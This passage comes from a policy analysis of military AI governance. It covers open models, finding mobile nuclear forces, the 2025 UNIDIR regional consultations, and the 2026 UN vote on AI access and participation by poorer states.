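Poorer states do not have to train their own models either. The Belfer Center thinks that high costs and export controls rule out national models for smaller states, but notes that they can license models from companies for military use. Open models spread further because anyone can download them. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. A supplier can end a licence in a crisis but cannot recall an open model that an army has already downloaded.

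One diplomatic case also suggests that a state's arsenal and its power to block a text count for more than its compute in talks on NC3. By most accounts, Russia got the sentence on human control removed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty draft in May 2026, and its leverage came from its warheads and the consensus rule rather than from computing power. South Korea, which has much better access to AI chips, wanted the sentence kept.

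### Finding missiles and submarines

Compute may matter more for finding an opponent's nuclear forces. Many states hide some of their missiles on trucks or submarines so that they can still retaliate after an attack. To find the trucks, an opponent would have to search huge numbers of satellite and radar images before the trucks moved again. To find the submarines, it would have to pick out faint signals in a noisy ocean. Both tasks involve far more data than watching for a launch, so chips would probably help. They could not replace the satellites and underwater sensors, though, and no public evidence shows that any state can reliably track all of another's hidden forces.

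Small arsenals would be the most exposed. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each missile truck, and each search succeeded or failed independently, it would have a 36 per cent chance of finding all the trucks in a force of 20, but only a 0.6 per cent chance in a force of 100. An attacker would rarely be satisfied with either chance, but the owner of 20 trucks would have more reason to worry.

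Pakistan and North Korea have relatively small arsenals and little compute, and they face opponents that have more of both or have powerful allies. If they feared that others could find their missiles, they might plan to launch sooner or let software speed up the launch order, which is what rules on human control are meant to prevent. A promise not to hunt for their nuclear forces might matter more to them than another sentence on human control. States with a lot of compute could make that promise, though it would be very hard to verify.

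## What states with little computing power ask for

Five regional consultations on military AI in 2025 give the fullest public picture of what governments with neither nuclear weapons nor much computing power want from the rules. Many such governments took part in four of them. Pakistan, which has reason to fear that better-equipped opponents could find its missiles, hosted the other.

### Five consultations

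Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised the series to prepare for the A Coruña summit, with France, Pakistan and Kenya as partners. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the five discussions, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* by Afina, who attended them all. South Korea and Spain paid for the study. Seven European governments and Microsoft also support the UNIDIR programme that carried it out.

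Government delegates compared national policies and reviewed the earlier summits. People from companies, universities, campaign groups and regional organisations joined them for an exercise and also had their own sessions.

| Region | Place and date in 2025 | Some points that participants stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | Too few voices from the Pacific islands; research institutions short of money |
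| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | Faster arms production because of the war in Ukraine; regulation need not slow innovation |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Nuclear escalation; human control; maintenance in state hands |
| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | AI in the hands of armed groups; lack of local data and technical skills |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Risks before benefits; objections to calling greater lethality an "opportunity" |

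In the exercise, participants played officials with two months to buy three AI systems: equipment for jamming radio and radar, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software that advises commanders. For each system they chose three safeguards from a list of ten. Reliability and information about how the supplier had trained and tested the system were popular throughout. Regular legal reviews were most popular for the advisory software, because its advice could lead directly to the use of force. Many participants in Islamabad wanted the buyer to take over all maintenance, which few chose in Geneva. Independent reviewers were popular in Geneva but got almost no votes in Islamabad.

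The groups differed in size, so Afina converted the votes into shares:

*share = votes for a safeguard ÷ all votes the region cast for that system*

This allows comparison between regions, but a few people can shift a small region's figures. If each person casts three votes, one vote is worth 1.7 per cent of the total with 20 people and 0.6 per cent with 60. Afina treats the results as indicative, not "representative of regional positions".

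That caution applies to the discussions too. They can show conflicting wishes and worries that recur in very different places, but the summary mostly attributes opinions to "a number of" participants, so readers cannot tell how many governments hold a view or what any of them would give up for it. The organisers also promote the summits, so a government that disliked them had little reason to come. Still, many states that had refused to endorse the Seoul text attended regularly, and some participants complained that the earlier summit texts had neglected unequal access to AI.

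### A seat, training, technology and independence

Participants wanted the countries of the Global South, the mostly poorer states of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to be "active architects" of the rules. Many states preferred to negotiate inside the UN. According to NDTV, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the UN's June 2026 meeting that concerns about unequal participation deserved careful consideration, and warned that the growing number of separate forums could produce competing rulebooks.

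They also asked for training for officials and researchers as well as soldiers. Several doubted that anyone would pay for it now that rich countries are cutting aid.

Some participants went further and asked for help building local computing capacity and data storage, and for suppliers to transfer technology as well as sell it. Singh also asked for rules that ensure "equitable access" to AI, particularly for developing countries, and that do not entrench existing divides. India is a slightly awkward representative for poor states, since it has nuclear weapons and its own framework for trustworthy military AI, which it was promoting at a side event the same day. It would benefit from the access it requested for others, but many governments with less to gain made the same request.

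Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, so they worry about their suppliers. Irma Arguello of NPSGlobal, an Argentine organisation, also spoke at the June meeting and later turned her remarks into a policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*. She argues that the urgent problem for most states is how to buy, license and operate such systems without "importing dependency". She wants buyers to investigate a product before they sign, secure the right to audit it, agree on how to report incidents, and plan how to retire it safely. An annex lists five questions for a government to settle before it signs a contract.

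Even a good contract may not be enough. Many participants in the consultations wanted full control of maintenance, yet most of them said their countries lacked the staff to maintain advanced systems. A supplier that keeps the job can withdraw support during a dispute, but the system may deteriorate if an army without engineers takes over. A gradual handover, with the supplier training local engineers until a fixed date, would cost more but limit both risks.

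Afina also reports a concern that buyers in the Global South could have no effective legal remedy against a foreign supplier after an accident unless the parties had agreed in advance who would be liable.

### Less military AI, or more of it

Some of these requests would restrain military AI and others would spread it. Several Latin American states welcomed AI for logistics and protecting civilians but thought using it to make weapons deadlier was the opposite of responsible use. Other governments saw AI in weapons and defensive systems as a benefit and wanted to be able to buy it.

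The same government can want open models and also want to keep AI away from armed groups, even though an insurgent group can download an open model as easily as an army can. Participants in every region feared that armed groups would get hold of AI, and those in Africa stressed this most. They also valued open models because these are cheap and do not depend on a foreign supplier's goodwill.

The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could at least try to separate the peaceful technology they promised to share from the weapons they banned. That separation looks harder with AI, because software that finds flood survivors in aerial images might find soldiers after some retraining. A government that promised to share civilian AI but withhold military AI would struggle to say which systems were which.

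A treaty that banned the sale of targeting software to any army that could not test it would reduce the number of untested systems on the battlefield. But it would not restrict armies that build their own software, and poorer buyers could fairly call it discriminatory. Help with testing would ease the conflict, because more armies could then meet the condition. Training is therefore the easiest request to grant without undermining limits, although an army that can test AI well will also find it easier to use.

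The conflict mostly disappears for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because a state without nuclear weapons has no launch system to put AI into and so has little to ask for except limits. Participants at the round tables said that AI should have no authority to decide, and wanted discussions to include the surveillance and warning software that informs a decision. They also regarded the 2024 promise by the American and Chinese presidents as "low-hanging fruit" for other nuclear-armed states to adopt.

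### The November vote on AI governance

States split openly over access to technology in late November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economics and development, adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft excludes military uses, so it would not limit weapons or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Reports differ on how many states abstained. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report based on the Russian mission's account, gives 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 states, in line with the 183 and 184 that voted on two other texts covered by the same release. However, 47 could be a copying error,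 since one of those texts also drew 47 abstentions.

Russia wrote the draft to support two UN bodies on civilian AI, the scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. It added language on technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the gap between rich and poor countries. During the negotiations, other governments accused Russia of creating parallel talks, quoting selectively from a summary of the dialogue, and focusing too much on open-source technology. RAPSI reports that Russia removed the most contentious passages.

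That did not satisfy the opponents. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. But Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

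The vote is only rough evidence of a split between states with technology and states without it. Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted no, as one might expect, but so did Paraguay. Mexico voted yes while asking Russia in effect to leave the two bodies' mandates alone. The sponsor probably influenced some governments as much as the text did. The 2025 resolution on military AI had won 167 votes, more than twice as many as this one. Governments apparently find it easier to agree on general principles for military AI than on who should share technology with whom.

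### When great powers speak for the excluded

Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft with Russia. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The state news outlet Sputnik headlined its story *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

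Russia and North Korea have been much less keen on inclusion when the subject is weapons. In 2024 they cast the only two votes against the first UN draft resolution on military AI, which 165 states supported in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Both also opposed the 2025 resolution, and Russia voted against opening the June 2026 meeting to scientists and companies. Russia shows the most concern for poorer states on subjects where their participation would not constrain its armed forces.

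*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China issued a "Xiong'an Vision" in October that calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. China also has an interest in this cooperation because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek supply open models. Wider use of these models would spread Chinese technology and perhaps create a new dependence on it.

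Mills also cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, or 61 per cent, had no part in any of seven major initiatives on AI governance. These states were excluded even if Russia or China has self-interested reasons for supporting them.

Funding is better evidence than speeches of a state's sincerity about wider participation. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. It evidently saw little value in a text on participation without that money. By this measure, South Korea and Spain, which funded UNIDIR's work on the consultations, do better than Russia, though the summit hosts still lead the drafting.

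### An equal vote and a real say

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, which let non-nuclear states pass resolution 80/23 on NC3 over the objections of six nuclear-armed states. But to participate effectively, a state also needs staff to study drafts, a delegate in the room when the wording changes, and enough technical knowledge to judge other governments' claims.

After the 2024 resolution on military AI, the UN Secretary-General invited every member state to contribute its views to a report. NDTV counts 30 countries that did, fewer than a fifth of the number that had voted for the draft resolution in committee. Some of the governments that didn't contribute may have had nothing to add, but states told Afina that poor coordination between their ministries was a key obstacle to taking a larger part in international talks. Several also gave the lack of a national policy as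 a reason for not endorsing the summit texts.

A rule that applies equally to every state can still be a heavier burden on those that were unprepared. Suppose a treaty requires an army to certify every major software update, at $2 million each time. That is $1,000 per drone for an army with 2,000 drones, but $100,000 per drone for an army with 20. A delegate with no engineer to consult might vote for the treaty and discover the cost later, whereas an engineer might have helped them propose that armies using the same software share one certificate.

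Whether a rule loses authority because some states had no part in drafting it depends largely on whom it binds. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would bind only the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia would have no excuse to break it just because Kenya did not help draft it, and Kenyans could still welcome the ban, as they could the private deal imagined earlier.

The certification rule is different because Kenya would have to obey it. If the drafters never learned how the rule would burden a small army, Kenya could object that it had no real say and that the rule does not work for it. Kenya would then have little reason to comply, whether on grounds of fair procedure or good results, even if its ambassador had formally voted yes.

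It is unfair to blame a government for not using its vote when its ministry has only two people to cover every disarmament forum. Each state should be able to find out what a text would demand of it, and to object before the wording is final. This is a more realistic requirement than equal preparation, since the largest powers will always have more lawyers.

### Travel money, shared experts and regional positions

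Paying for travel seems to change who speaks. From 2020, several Western governments funded and trained women diplomats, mainly from developing countries, to attend the UN's cybersecurity talks, and women went on to deliver about half of the statements. It is harder to show that the negotiated text changed as a result. Donors also choose whom to sponsor, so a UN-controlled fund would attract less suspicion than one run by governments with a stake in the outcome.

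The consultations are a kind of assistance, and African participants credited the 2024 round with prompting new national strategies on military AI. The timing is consistent with that claim, but governments elsewhere were writing strategies too. Nairobi hosted consultations in 2024 and 2025, yet only four African states appear on Spain's list of endorsers of the A Coruña text. Better preparation does not necessarily lead more governments to sign, and it may give a government better reasons to refuse.

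Shared experts could help small delegations assess technical claims. The General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so diplomats would need another body for questions about weapons. In the buying exercise, independent reviewers did poorly in the voting in every region, partly because participants worried about confidential information. Some suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the work to a parliamentary body. Experts who advise a buyer and report only to it would therefore probably be more welcome than outside auditors.

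Regional positions let one well-prepared delegation speak for many. Richer states already do this, as Ireland and Canada did in November, and South-East Asia's defence ministers agreed on a joint statement on AI in early 2025. But states in the same region often disagree. Mexico wrote resolution 80/23 and Argentina voted against it, while Mexico and Paraguay took opposite sides on the Russian draft.

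Countries that buy similar systems may have more in common than neighbouring countries do. Participants in the consultations wanted an international guideline on what to demand from suppliers, and a group of buyers could turn it into standard contract terms on testing, maintenance and liability. A company would find these terms harder to refuse if twenty small armies demanded them instead of one, because it would lose a good deal of business.
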